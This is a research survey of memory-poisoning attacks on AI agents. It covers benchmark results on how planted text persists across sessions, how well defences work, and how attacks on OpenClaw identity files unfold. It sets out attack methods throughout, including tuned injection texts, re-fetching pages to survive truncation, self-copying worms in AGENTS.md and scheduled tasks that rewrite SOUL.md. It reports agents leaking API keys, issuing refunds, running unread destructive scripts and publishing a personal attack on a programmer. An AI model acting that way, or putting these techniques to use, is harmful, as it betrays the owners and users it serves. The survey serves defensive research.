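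Across four combinations of agent and model, rules planted through outside content changed 59–76% of the later decisions they targeted. On average, 55.7% of later sessions produced finished work that contained the attacker's choice and showed no visible sign of trouble. Every later task included a decision that the rule covered, so these figures are comparable to the results for related requests. Getting the rule into memory was easier than it would usually be, because the first task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a way of working.

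The rates vary widely between systems. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) tested Claude Code and OpenClaw with several models. The agents saved 61.7–77.5% of the malicious rules, and the attacks succeeded in later sessions 30.8–92.5% of the time. *Is it my preference?* (2026) compared a new attack with one that Pulipaka and colleagues had developed. The earlier attack made agents choose the attacker's tool in about 69% of cases and leak private information in about 48%, with standard deviations of around 30 points. This is useful evidence that the attack works for another team, but a single average is a poor guide to how any particular assistant will behave.

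### Defences and newer models

Pulipaka and colleagues tested three prompt-based defences against planted memories. The first was a short warning in the system prompt not to save things based on outside content. The second was a longer warning, which an automated search had improved by studying failed attempts. The third combined the short warning with markers labelling the document as untrusted. The researchers then reran their search for attack wordings with the defences in place, to see what an attacker who knew about them could do. In the table, the first number is the percentage of behaviour goals that the original attack wrote to memory, and the second is the percentage for the adapted attack.

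| Defence | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short warning | 96.8 → 93.2 | 94.6 → 90.4 | 21.0 → 6.6 | 0 → 0 | 86.6 → 98.8 | 89.4 → 96.6 |
| Improved warning | 0 → 2.6 | 1.2 → 15.2 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 6.2 → 64.6 | 0.4 → 25.2 |
| Short warning and markers | 16.0 → 26.4 | 1.8 → 2.6 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0.2 | 3.4 → 3.0 | 68.2 → 56.4 |

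The improved warning failed badly on Kimi once the attack changed, even though the researchers had tuned it partly on an earlier Kimi model. It had looked close to a solution against the original attack. The markers protected Kimi but not DeepSeek, and only Sonnet and Gemini did well with both stronger defences. The two warnings did little harm to ordinary use, since the models still saved nearly everything users directly asked them to remember.

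Another option is to inspect the document before the assistant acts on it. A small open model, Gemma 4 26B, flagged at least 99.9% of documents containing hidden instructions and none of the harmless ones. It also usually located the hostile text precisely enough for software to remove it and keep the rest.

The researchers also trained activation probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal activity, much as the MIND defence does. On six open models, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.93–0.99, which is the chance that a probe scores a random hostile document higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The probes worked just as well on GPT-OSS-20B, which never saved the planted record in 250 attempts, so they seem to detect the presence of a hidden instruction rather than predict whether the model will obey it. That is enough for a filter, but the study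 reports no attacks designed to evade either the probes or the Gemma scanner.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since May 2026, so the figures for individual models are already dated. One later test, in *SAFE-Mem* (2026), gave GPT-5.6-terra a defence that lets an assistant store an outside claim only as a description of what the source said. The defence then limits the claim's influence on the assistant according to where the claim came from and what the user has asked for. With this defence, GPT-5.6-terra stored the injected content in 38.0% of cases, more often than with any other defence in the comparison. This doesn't show that newer models are safer than GPT-5.5, because GPT-5.5's 99.8% came from a different attack with no defence.

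*SAFE-Mem* stores the content by design, so that the assistant can still answer a user who asks what the document claimed. The measure that matters is the attacks' final success rate, which rose by at most 1.4 percentage points when they were adapted to *SAFE-Mem*. The same attacks gained up to 20 points against undefended agents. A rival defence, A-MemGuard, checks memories against one another, which attackers can exploit by planting the same claim several times in different words. On GPT-4o-mini, attacks got past it 36.0% of the time with three copies and 68.1% with five, because the copies became the consensus. The rate for *SAFE-Mem* stayed below 8%.

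Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) built the set of attacks used in that comparison. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, they found that existing defences against prompt injection don't cover memory poisoning, and that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more readily are easier to exploit. This is awkward for developers, because a memory feature is meant to help an assistant readily remember things and bring them up at the right moment.

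## How long does planted content last?

In simulations, planted content can still change what an agent does 100 sessions after the attack. How often it does so depends mainly on how the software loads memories. A record that loads in every session can have a steady effect, but one the software must search for usually matters less as other memories accumulate.

*MemoryDojo* (November 2026) measures how the effect changes over time by planting one piece of text and then giving the agent a long run of ordinary tasks.

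### One planted text, up to 60 sessions

The benchmark contains 155 sequences of tasks, with one session per task. In 93 sequences, the agent works in a single area (office work, travel, banking or the messaging app Slack) for 3 to 35 sessions. Another 31 mix the four areas and run for 5 to 60 sessions. The remaining 31 repeat the mixed tasks but start with about 50 conversations with a user already in the memory store.

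The attacker acts only once, normally in the first session, by adding text to the end of something a tool returns, such as an email. The text is an instruction to do one specific thing, such as transfer $10 to a certain account or recommend a certain hotel. Before each later session, the software retrieves memories and adds them to a fresh context window. After the session, it processes the transcript and updates the memory store.

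*MemoryDojo* reports three rates:

retrieval rate = later sessions that retrieve planted content / all later sessions

share of tasks affected = later sessions in which the agent does what the attacker wanted / all later sessions

share of sequences affected = sequences with at least one affected task / all sequences

The share of tasks affected equals the retrieval rate multiplied by how often the agent acts on planted content that it has retrieved. Take A-MEM, a system that saves each session as a note and links it to related notes. In the single-area sequences, the agent retrieved planted content in 93.37% of later sessions and acted on it in 47.13% of those:

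93.37% × 47.13% = 44.0%

The table gives the same rates, as percentages, for all five memory systems in the benchmark. The agents ran on GPT-5.6-Luna.

| System | Retrieved | Acted on when retrieved | Tasks affected | Sequences affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 93.4 | 47.1 | 44.0 | 71.0 |
| Graphiti | 30.6 | 30.4 | 9.3 | 30.1 |
| Letta | 72.2 | 64.1 | 46.3 | 50.5 |
| Mem0 | 71.7 | 29.3 | 21.0 | 39.8 |
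| Memora | 92.8 | 32.1 | 29.8 | 66.7 |

These figures are for attack texts that another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, tuned to each memory system using a description of the system and the results of practice runs in a separate environment. The selection favoured texts that affected many later tasks. Without tuning, the attack affected 7.8–21.0% of later tasks.

In Letta, the attack affected 46.3% of tasks but only 50.5% of sequences, so where it worked at all, it worked on most of the tasks that followed. Memora's agents were more erratic, with two-thirds of sequences affected but less than a third of tasks. (The comparison is rough, because long sequences contribute more tasks.)

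An uneventful first session is also weak evidence that planted text will have no effect later. With A-MEM, agents followed the instructions in the tuned text in 19.4% of the sessions in which they first read it and in 44.0% of later sessions. The rate was higher in later sessions for all five systems.

### Why the effect fades in some systems

In the mixed sequences, the share of tasks affected fell with distance from the planting session in A-MEM, Graphiti, Mem0 and Memora, but in Letta it stayed at about 15% from the first ten sessions to beyond the thirtieth.

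Letta keeps some of its notes in core memory, blocks of text that go into the context window every time, and the rest in stores that it searches. A record in core memory therefore doesn't have to be selected over other records to appear in the context window. In one traced run, Letta wrote the attacker's instruction into a core block after session 1, and that block was still first in the agent's list of memories before session 20.

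The other four systems rely on search. A-MEM returns five notes at a time, Graphiti ten facts and Mem0 up to 20. Every session can add new records, so a planted one usually has to outrank more of them in session 40 than in session 4. In most of these systems, retrieval rates fell along with the effect, as expected if other records were displacing the planted one from the search results.

What a system returns matters as much as what it stores. Graphiti keeps the full text of each session, but its search returns only short facts about how people and things are related. The tuned text entered the store in every single-area run but reached the agent in fewer than a third of later sessions. Memora, by contrast, may return a whole session, including the attacker's text, because one harmless fact from it matches the user's request.

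The decline is less certain long after the planting, because only six of the 31 mixed sequences are long enough to include a task more than 30 sessions later. The late figures therefore rest on much less data than the early ones and come from a partly different set of sequences.

### When the store already has a history

In real use, an assistant has often stored months of memories before it reads a hostile document. To imitate this, *MemoryDojo* loaded an average of 48 recorded conversations, about 500 messages, before the mixed tasks began. The table compares results without and with this history, again as percentages.

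| System | Retrieved | Tasks affected | Sequences affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0 → 38.0 | 8.2 → 4.7 | 46.8 → 31.5 |
| Graphiti | 13.2 → 5.3 | 2.7 → 1.5 | 25.0 → 12.9 |
| Letta | 55.7 → 7.9 | 14.3 → 0 | 37.9 → 0 |
| Mem0 | 38.0 → 19.4 | 6.4 → 2.6 | 32.3 → 21.8 |
| Memora | 74.4 → 44.2 | 8.4 → 5.3 | 60.5 → 45.2 |

In A-MEM and Memora, the history made the planted record harder to find. When agents did retrieve it, they acted on it in about 12% of sessions, with or without the history.

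Letta went from the most affected system to the only one with no affected tasks. It still stored the planted content in 96% of runs, but probably no longer in core memory, because notes from the earlier conversations were already there. Planting the text halfway through the single-area sequences similarly cut Letta's share of affected tasks from 46.3% to 6.7%. The same design can therefore make an attack last a long time or stop it almost completely, depending on whether the planted text arrives before or after the user's own information.

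A low share of affected tasks can still mean that many users have a problem, and an attacker who wants a bank transfer needs to succeed only once. In Memora, 5.3% of the 2,596 later tasks, or about 138, were affected. These were spread over 56 of the 124 runs, an average of about two and a half in each of those runs.

Most of the harm also stays close to the attacker's subject. In the mixed sequences without a history, A-MEM's agents did what the attacker wanted in 22.3% of tasks in the targeted area and 3.5% of tasks elsewhere. They retrieved the planted content in 82% of the targeted tasks and 66% of the others, so most of the gap came from how often they used the content after retrieving it. This agrees with what Pulipaka and colleagues found for goal-adjacent and goal-distant requests in a single session, and extends it to many sessions.

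### Originals and copies

Planted content can reach a later session in two ways. *MemoryDojo* uses "persistence" for cases where the later session retrieves an entry that the system wrote or changed during the planting session. In propagation, the later session retrieves a different entry that has picked up the content since then. Suppose an agent with the Northfell record writes a packing list that recommends Northfell boots, and the software saves a note about the list. The store now has two records that favour Northfell, though the attacker wrote to it only once.

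For A-MEM with the tuned text, 37.2% of the sessions that retrieved planted content retrieved only originals, 13.3% retrieved only copies, and 49.6% retrieved both. The copies arose when agents repeated the content or acted on it, or when the memory system revised older entries. They didn't come from the software saving the same memory again, because *MemoryDojo* leaves retrieved memories out of the transcripts it saves.

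Tuning the attack text raised the share of these sessions with at least one copy from 28% to 50%, averaged over the five systems. Agents also acted on retrieved content more often. The researchers suggest that several records with the same message can make it look like an established requirement. This is plausible, but the effect may also run the other way, since an agent that obeys more often leaves more copies.

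### Surviving truncation and summaries

The simplest kind of memory keeps recent text in the context window and drops the oldest when the window is full, so planted text should disappear by itself. In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found a way around this. (Their attack is separate from ZombieAgent, Radware's attack on ChatGPT.) The planted text makes the agent reopen the attacker's web page before each action, so a fresh copy enters the window before the old one drops out. The text stayed in the window throughout more than 20 rounds, while ordinary injections vanished once the window had filled.

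This is closer to planting the text again each time than to the text surviving, because the page has to stay online and the agent has to be able to open it. If someone took the page down or blocked its address, the planted text would presumably drop out like any other text.

Yang and colleagues also tested agents that search a database of 3,000 entries. They exposed the agents to the hostile content over 300 rounds, which left about 240 copies in the database, although their abstract describes turning a one-time injection into a lasting compromise. With so many copies, it is less surprising that unrelated requests retrieved some of them. The result is weak evidence of how long a single planted record would keep being retrieved.

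Summarising hindered the attack much more than truncation did. The attack succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent saved its raw history, about 12% when it saved written reflections on what had happened, and between 3% and 15% when it saved condensed lessons.

Shorter instructions get through summaries more easily. In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied memory control-flow attacks, in which a stored rule changes which tools an agent uses or their order. One such rule makes the agent always choose a riskier version of its email tool. A summarising step cut the share of rules that entered the store from 97–100% to 61–64%, but every rule that got through still changed the agent's choice of tool. The result probably differs from that of *Zombie Agents* because Yang and colleagues' planted text was a long list of demands, whereas a one-sentence preference is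 what a summary is supposed to keep.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the wrong choice of tool would last through a series of ordinary tasks. It did in 100% of trials on GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for more than 30 rounds according to the paper's introduction. With a clean memory store or a harmless preference, the agent never made the wrong choice. The test conditions were close to ideal for an attacker. The agent's instructions told it to follow the user's stored preference, the software placed that preference in the prompt, and in the published examples the request to save it came through the user's own chat. The experiment is good evidence that a rule keeps its effect through repeated tasks, but it doesn't test whether the rule would remain in a busy memory store.

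Adding 100 harmless records lowered the success rate only to 91.7% on GPT-5 mini and 94.4% on Claude, and left it at 100% on Gemini. In *MemoryDojo*, about 50 earlier conversations interfered with the planted content much more, probably because the systems had to pick it out of long, varied sessions.

Some attackers could design a record to survive being rewritten. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this by joining a trigger and a harmful claim in one statement. They also made the trigger resemble the name of a person or place, because language models tend to copy names exactly when they rewrite text. After planting the record, they ran 10 to 40 rounds of harmless dialogue while the memory system performed one of three kinds of maintenance.

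| Maintenance | Attack success after 10 rounds | After 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Merging related memories | 96% | 92% |
| Updating old memories | 96% | 95% |
| Discarding less important memories | 95% | 90% |

Each kind of maintenance has a weakness that helps the planted record survive. Merging tends to keep a connected statement in one piece. Updating usually replaces memories that resemble the new information, and Wang and colleagues had tuned the trigger so that records containing it looked unlike ordinary ones. A system that discards unimportant memories may keep a record that sounds important. Merging did more damage to the agent's real memories than to the planted record, with accuracy on ordinary questions falling from 93% to 81% over the same 40 rounds.

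These success rates count only questions that contain the trigger. They show that the record remained ready for use, as in AgentPoison, but not how often a user would activate it.

### Records that wait for a topic

An attacker can make a record more likely to take effect by tying it to a subject that most users eventually mention. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a simulated email assistant. The assistant reads one hostile email and stores a rule about a sensitive topic: finance, health, law, tax or identity documents. When the user asks about that topic, for example their tax return, after as many as 100 ordinary sessions, the assistant answers and also emails the user's message to the attacker.

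After 100 sessions, Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked the message in 80–100% of tests, depending on the memory system, and GPT-5-mini did so in 15–85%. Gemini's rate fluctuated over the 100 sessions but did not steadily decline.

Success rates varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. Das and colleagues repeated the 100-session test 20 times with the ordinary sessions in random order. The success rate had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points when the assistant searched its past conversations, and 33 points when it kept recent text in the context window. With the context window, the success rate was 100% in 14 of the 20 runs and much lower in the rest. Whether a particular user is safe may therefore depend on the order of their earlier conversations.

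The success rate with the context window was high, probably because 100 short sessions usually didn't fill Gemini's very large window, so the hostile email was still there. That would explain the difference from *Zombie Agents*, where ordinary injections soon dropped out.

The lack of a steady decline can also be consistent with *MemoryDojo*. The 100 ordinary sessions avoided the sensitive topics, so they added few records that would compete with the planted one when the user asked about tax. In *MemoryDojo*, by contrast, many later tasks covered the same area as the planted content. A record's age seems to matter less than how many other records match the same request.

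### Sessions are not days

All five studies measure time in sessions, tasks or rounds of dialogue. Sixty sessions would take 20 days for someone who opens an assistant three times a day, and more than a year for someone who uses it once a week. Competition from other records depends on how many have built up, so a planted record could remain easy to find for much longer in a little-used account.

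Other influences do depend on calendar time, including expiry dates and the new models that companies release every few months. The simulations leave these out because they keep the software and the model fixed throughout a run.

None of the five studies followed a live account for weeks. Lin and colleagues describe an agent retrieving a poisoned entry "days or weeks later", but as an example of how an attack could unfold, not as a measured result. The longest demonstration on a commercial product, Unit 42's test, covered several days.

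A study of a live account would need a second account with the same history but no planted record. If the company changed its model during the study, the answers from both accounts might shift, and without the second account a researcher could mistake the shift for the planted record losing its effect.

### What ends an attack

A planted record can stay in the store but stop affecting behaviour because the assistant retrieves other records instead. The assistant may retrieve the planted record again if the user deletes some of the competing records or asks a question that matches it more closely.

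A memory system overwrites a planted record only when it receives new information about the same subject. Das and colleagues used a version of Mem0 that compares new facts with old ones and resolves contradictions. Their attack still succeeded in 80–85% of tests after 100 sessions, but nothing in those sessions was likely to contradict the planted rule about tax questions. The add-only version of Mem0 in *MemoryDojo* doesn't overwrite records.

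Correcting the assistant may not help either. Xu and colleagues had the user say, partway through a session, that they now wanted only the safe tools. In every trial, the agent later went back to the risky tool, even though the correction was in the same conversation. The stored rule hadn't changed, and the software kept showing it to the agent. An assistant whose instructions gave less weight to stored preferences might have done better, but changing the rule itself is more reliable.

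Das and colleagues mention that companies patched the flaws used in many public demonstrations soon after the demonstrations appeared. Patching limits how long any one exploit works, but it doesn't show what happened to records already in users' accounts. The same is true of OpenAI's 2024 fix for leaking conversations.

Changing the model can weaken an attack or strengthen it. With Letta, the same tuned texts affected 46.3% of later tasks on GPT-5.6-Luna but 4.9% on GPT-5.4-mini. With Memora, they affected 29.8% on GPT-5.6-Luna and 48.7% on GPT-5.4-mini. The model that writes the memories changed too, so the differences don't come only from how the agents responded. Users can't assume that moving their assistant to a new model has made an old planted record harmless.

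A planted memory in ChatGPT's saved list, such as Rehberger's maintenance notice, stays until the user deletes it and then stops having an effect. Deletion is the most direct remedy, and it works well when there is one record and the user can see it.

### Why deleting the first record may not be enough

Planted content may have spread by the time a user notices a problem. In the single-area tests of A-MEM with tuned text, 62.8% of the sessions that retrieved planted content retrieved at least one copy. Deleting only the original entries just before one of those sessions would have left the copy in the store. Deleting the originals early would have prevented many of the copies.

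Copies also collect in places users rarely see. Lin and colleagues list conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, general lessons an agent has drawn from experience, and stores that several agents share. Deleting a note from a visible list may leave its content in any of these. A system that rebuilds its notes from old conversations could recreate the deleted note.

Copies of a procedure can be harder to recognise than copies of a fact. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment by Shang and colleagues in which an agent learned new skills from the results of using old ones, some of which were harmful. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the agent's lost performance. Also removing everything descended from them recovered more, but not all. The descendants need not have contained the original text, so searching for that text might not have found them.

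One solution is for the software to record which sources went into each memory, so that deleting a source also removes everything derived from it. A system called LinEra does this by using encryption to make the derived memories unreadable. Deletion can also remove much legitimate information, because long summaries mix it with hostile text. Lin and colleagues report that when the system summarised whole sessions, deleting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories, and its score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When each summary covered only four turns, the same deletion erased 3.8% of the derived memories and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7.

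Another option is to restore the whole store from a snapshot, which removes the copies without anyone having to find them, provided the snapshot predates the planting. This also removes whatever the user has legitimately added since the snapshot, unless the software can replay the harmless sessions. Neither method can recall an email the agent has already sent.

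## What happens when the planted text is in the files that define the agent?

The agent takes harmful actions far more often, at least when a later request matches the planted text. In the main experiment, though, planting text in the agent's identity files had a smaller effect than planting false facts in its ordinary memory file.

### The files and how they change

OpenClaw keeps its notes in a folder called the workspace, alongside files that describe the agent. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, AGENTS.md contains operating instructions, SOUL.md describes the agent's persona and boundaries, IDENTITY.md gives its name and manner, and USER.md lists its owner's preferences and relationships. MEMORY.md contains lasting facts and past decisions. The workspace can also contain skills, which are written instructions, sometimes with a script, that give the agent added abilities.

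OpenClaw loads AGENTS.md, SOUL.md and USER.md in every session, much as Letta loads its core memory. According to the documentation, it loads MEMORY.md only in private sessions with the owner. In a group chat, the agent would therefore still read a line planted in SOUL.md but should not see one planted in MEMORY.md.

The agent can edit these files. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* includes the words "This file is yours to evolve" and an instruction to tell the user about any change. The agent loads the files, reads outside material as it works, may rewrite some of the files, and starts its next session with the new versions.

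### An attack on a live agent

In *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), Wang, Tu and colleagues tested this in April 2026 on an OpenClaw agent with access to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and the files on a Mac Mini. The researchers owned all the accounts, ran Stripe in test mode and sent emails only to themselves. They chose 12 harmful outcomes. Six were leaks of private data, such as a passport scan or the owner's API keys, and six were actions that are hard to undo, such as refunding all recent payments or permanently deleting emails.

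Each attack had two phases. In the first, a prompt led the agent to edit one of its files, or the researchers installed a malicious skill. In the second, usually in a new session, another prompt triggered the harmful action. In one case, the agent first recorded a made-up habit of issuing refunds. When a later message asked for the usual refunds, the agent refunded a batch of payments without checking. Without the record, it treated the same request as a serious financial decision and asked for confirmation.

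The researchers tested each model on 76 attacks and 12 comparison cases with nothing planted, running each five times. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Model | Nothing planted | Identity files | Facts | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7 | 85.4 | 89.2 | 88.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7 | 75.4 | 83.3 | 71.5 |
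| GPT-5.4 | 25.0 | 63.1 | 80.8 | 57.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0 | 33.1 | 44.2 | 55.4 |
| Average | 24.6 | 64.3 | 74.4 | 68.3 |

About a quarter of the harmful requests worked on an untouched agent (first column). Planting text in identity files raised the success rate by about 40 percentage points.

### Did identity files have a special effect?

The identity column covers 26 attacks on SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md, USER.md and AGENTS.md. The facts column combines 12 attacks on MEMORY.md with 12 that put false context into the same conversation and changed no file. The separate rates Wang and colleagues give for these two groups imply that attacks on MEMORY.md alone succeeded about 79% of the time, which widens the gap with the identity files.

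Attacks on identity files succeeded less often than attacks on MEMORY.md in both phases. On average, the agents made the requested edit in 84% of attempts on identity files and 93% of attempts on MEMORY.md. When the researchers planted the text themselves, the agents took the harmful action in 80% of cases for identity files and 91% for MEMORY.md. Opus 4.6 was the most resistant, accepting 65.4% of the identity edits. Some models were especially unlikely to change AGENTS.md, which contains the agent's rules.

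Success rates vary much more within the skills column than its overall figures show. When the malicious part of a skill was written instructions, the attack succeeded 75.0% of the time on Sonnet but only 3.3% on Opus. When it was a script, the attack succeeded every time on both, because the agent ran the code without reading it. One skill looked up the owner's internet address while its script silently deleted the agent's whole workspace. GPT-5.4 sometimes read a script first and refused to run it, but still ran the harmful code in 77.1% of cases. Script attacks provide little evidence about an agent's goals when the agent runs the code unread, because it never considers the harmful action.

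Wang and colleagues argue that planting false facts changes what the agent believes, while altering its identity files changes whom it trusts. In their example, the attacker adds a web address to USER.md as the owner's backup location. When later asked to back up the API keys, the agent sends them to that address. It still treats the keys as sensitive but regards the destination as approved.

This distinction isn't entirely clear, because a false backup address is also a false fact about the owner and could just as easily be in MEMORY.md. The study doesn't give separate results for the four identity files, so it can't show whether rewriting the agent's role in SOUL.md has a different effect from adding an address to USER.md. It also doesn't test for a broader effect, because the researchers wrote each later request to match the planted text.

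The first phase was also easier than an attack by a real outsider would be. The test software sent its prompts to the agent through Telegram, a chat app that owners use to give OpenClaw instructions. The high edit rates therefore mostly show that agents will change their files when someone in the chat asks. *ZoneClaw* is stronger evidence about outsiders, because its attackers controlled only emails, chat posts, forum posts and marketplace listings. The agents read these during ordinary work and wrote the attacker's claims into AGENTS.md, MEMORY.md or a file of notes about tools. The attacks succeeded in 372 of 480 trials (77.5%) across four models. In one scenario, a forum post led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to record the wrong source for some information, and the agent used that source in the later session in all 30 trials.

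### Defences and what they cost

Wang and colleagues tried three defences on Sonnet 4.5, the model on which attacks succeeded most often. They added safety facts to MEMORY.md (for example, that refunds are irreversible), safety rules to AGENTS.md, or a skill with a checklist to go through before any serious action. The table shows the percentage of attacks that still succeeded.

| Defence | Nothing planted | Identity files | Facts | Skills |
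|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 85.4 | 89.2 | 88.5 |
| Safety facts in MEMORY.md | 8.3 | 36.2 | 35.8 | 76.9 |
| Safety rules in AGENTS.md | 13.3 | 49.2 | 55.0 | 75.4 |
| Checklist skill | 1.7 | 9.2 | 17.5 | 63.8 |

Safety text in the memory file worked better than safety text in the instruction file. The two texts differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the file, but the result doesn't support the idea that agents give AGENTS.md more weight.

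The checklist probably did best because it applies when the agent is about to act. Its first question is whether the owner clearly asked for the action or the agent inferred it from stored notes. The checklist couldn't stop scripts that the agent never read, and it helped only when the researchers loaded it at the start of each session. When they installed it without loading it, attacks through identity files still succeeded 76.2% of the time.

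A fourth defence protected the files themselves by adding a rule to AGENTS.md that told the agent to show the owner any lasting change and wait for approval before saving it. The average success rate of malicious edits to memory and identity files fell from 87.0% to 5.0%, but the rate for legitimate updates, such as recording a refund policy, also fell, from 100% to about 6%. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents can't tell malicious edits from legitimate updates, so protecting the files stops the agent from learning.

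That conclusion may be too pessimistic. The rule told the agent to wait, and the test seems to have counted every unsaved update as blocked. A real owner could have read the proposed refund policy and approved it. The drawbacks might then be an extra message for each update and the risk that a busy owner starts approving everything.

*ZoneClaw* tries to let an agent keep learning by separating what it remembers from what it may act on. The workspace has a policy that no agent can edit, a set of trusted notes, and a set of untrusted notes for claims from outside. One part of the system reads outside material and can write only to the untrusted notes. The part that carries out tasks never sees those notes. A gatekeeper moves a claim into the trusted notes only after checking it against the policy and the existing trusted notes.

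This cut successful attacks from 372 to 6 of 480 trials, and the agents completed the user's task correctly in 458. In a separate test, the gatekeeper approved all the harmless facts in each of 30 trials and never approved the planted procedure. Attackers who knew the design also failed in all 30 attempts. The prototype relies on separate prompts and tool permissions, so an attacker who gained control of the computer could get around it.

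Other developers restrict or inspect the files. In *L3M* (2026), a design for agents that modify themselves, each agent edits its own copy of a persona, and only a human can publish changes to the shared version. This would stop one altered agent from changing the others. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, scans SOUL.md for signs of prompt injection before using it as the agent's identity. Such a scan might well miss a plain sentence about a backup address.

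Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026), in *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, score each edit instead. They compute embeddings of a file before and after a change, take the difference *d* (scaled to a standard length), and calculate

score = *d·w* + *b*

where *w* and *b* come from edits that people have already labelled. A positive score means that the edit makes the agent more inclined to seek private data. The method got the direction right for 91.2% of 68 edits to skill files, while GPT-5.4 got all of them right when simply asked. The researchers had written the edits to be clear examples, and they judged the text of the files without running the agents.

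### Why these files matter more for goals

Unlike a saved preference for Northfell boots, which concerns shopping, a line in AGENTS.md or SOUL.md can state the agent's purpose. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* follows OpenAI's advice to put an agent's general behaviour, tone and goals in its high-priority instructions. Text in these files is always in the context window and can apply to any request. If planted text can change an assistant's goals at all, these files are a likely place for it to happen.

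In a small test in *ZoneClaw*, researchers gave GPT-5.5 a harmless stored rule to add a short section on risks and assumptions to suitable written work, then set it 30 office tasks that didn't mention the rule. The section appeared in 14 of the 30 results. It appeared in four when the agent's memory contained a contrary policy, and in none when the rule was absent or the user's request overrode it. The rule affected many kinds of work, but the agent dropped it when the user objected, as one would expect with a standing instruction.

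*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) examined a broader change, in an agent's general manner. The original self-description called for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty, and an edited version called for quick, decisive ones. The agent, running on GPT-4.1-mini, faced five difficult decisions, such as how to handle a suspicious payment. Another model scored its decisiveness at 2.0 with the original description and 7.0 with the edited one.

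Tallam also let the agent build up memories under the edited description and then restored the original. The score fell only to 5.4, so the share of the change that remained was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

This suggests that restoring an identity file may not undo the effects of the altered version once they have reached the agent's memory. But the memories came from conversations in which users said they preferred speed and confidence, so the agent may simply have been following those preferences. Tallam didn't test an agent that had the same conversations under the original description, which would have distinguished between the two explanations. The experiment also had no attacker, and it concerned a decisive manner rather than a goal.

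*Your Agent, Their Asset* likewise tested for 12 harmful actions that the researchers had chosen in advance. An agent that sends API keys to a false backup address may still be trying to do what its owner asked. A change of goals would require the agent to pursue the attacker's aims in unrelated tasks or find new ways to achieve them, and Wang and colleagues didn't check for either.

### Identity files altered outside the main experiment

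Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* shows an attack on SOUL.md that starts with hidden text in a document. The text led an OpenClaw agent to connect itself to a Telegram bot that the attacker controlled. Through the bot, the attacker had the agent create a scheduled task on the computer. Every two minutes, the task rewrote SOUL.md so that the agent would fetch new instructions from the attacker's server. The task would keep running even if the owner removed the bot, and it would overwrite a restored SOUL.md within two minutes. As with MemoryTrap, much of the persistence came from the compromised computer.

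In *AgentWorm* (2026), the planted text copies itself into two parts of AGENTS.md. One part runs at the start of every session, and the other makes the agent add the attack to its ordinary replies, where other agents may read it. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes an agent that read a hostile file and, before starting any work, wrote in its own MEMORY.md that it should contact an outside service. The service later returned a document containing the same instruction. The agent checked the document against the planted record in its memory, found that they matched, and accepted it.

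An agent involved in a February 2026 incident may have changed its own identity file. The OpenClaw agent, called MJ Rathbun, published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code for matplotlib, a Python library. The programmer's account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reproduces the agent's identity file, SOUL.md, which described it as a programming "God" and instructed it not to back down. The anonymous operator denied ordering the attack and didn't know when some lines were added to the file. The agent had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, so outside content might have influenced any edits it made.

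The programmer thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction. He thinks the operator probably wrote several of the lines and the agent added or changed others. Nothing in his account shows that an outsider planted text in the file. OpenClaw recommends keeping the workspace in Git, a tool that records each saved version of a file. A complete Git history would have shown when each line appeared, and logs from the same sessions might have shown what the agent had been reading.

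## Does a planted memory change the assistant's goals or only its actions?

On the evidence so far, a planted memory probably changes only the assistant's actions, although very few experiments could have detected a change in its goals. Most of the planted records that researchers have tested work as false facts or stored rules, and an assistant can act on either while still trying to do what its user wants.

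### Facts, instructions and goals

A false fact changes the information the assistant works from. If Northfell, the fictional boot company, plants a note that the user loves its boots, the assistant recommends them because it is trying to please the user. A standing instruction fixes what the assistant does in a particular situation, such as naming Northfell whenever someone mentions hiking. A goal is an outcome the assistant works towards, and it leaves the method open. An assistant with the goal of raising Northfell's sales would recommend the boots, but it might also criticise a rival brand or steer a conversation about birthday presents towards walking.

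The difference shows when circumstances change. If Northfell stopped making boots, an assistant with the false fact would look for a similar pair the user might like. An assistant with the standing instruction would probably go on naming Northfell, and one with the goal would move on to Northfell's jackets.

The wording of a planted record doesn't determine whether it will change the assistant's goals or only its actions. A note that states a goal can produce only a narrow habit. Memory software can also turn one kind of record into another. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) found that memory systems often strip away the personal context of a preference and store it as a general directive. In every model the study tested, biased memories changed the settings that agents chose for their tools.

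### Four signs of a changed goal

A changed goal should affect tasks unrelated to the planted record. This sign can easily mislead, because a planted rule with a broad enough condition would also apply to everything the user does, even if the assistant's goals hadn't changed.

If the planted memory changed the assistant's goal, the assistant should also respond to the failure of its usual method by trying another that no stored text describes. This is the most telling of the four signs, because the assistant can't be following a stored rule when it uses such a method.

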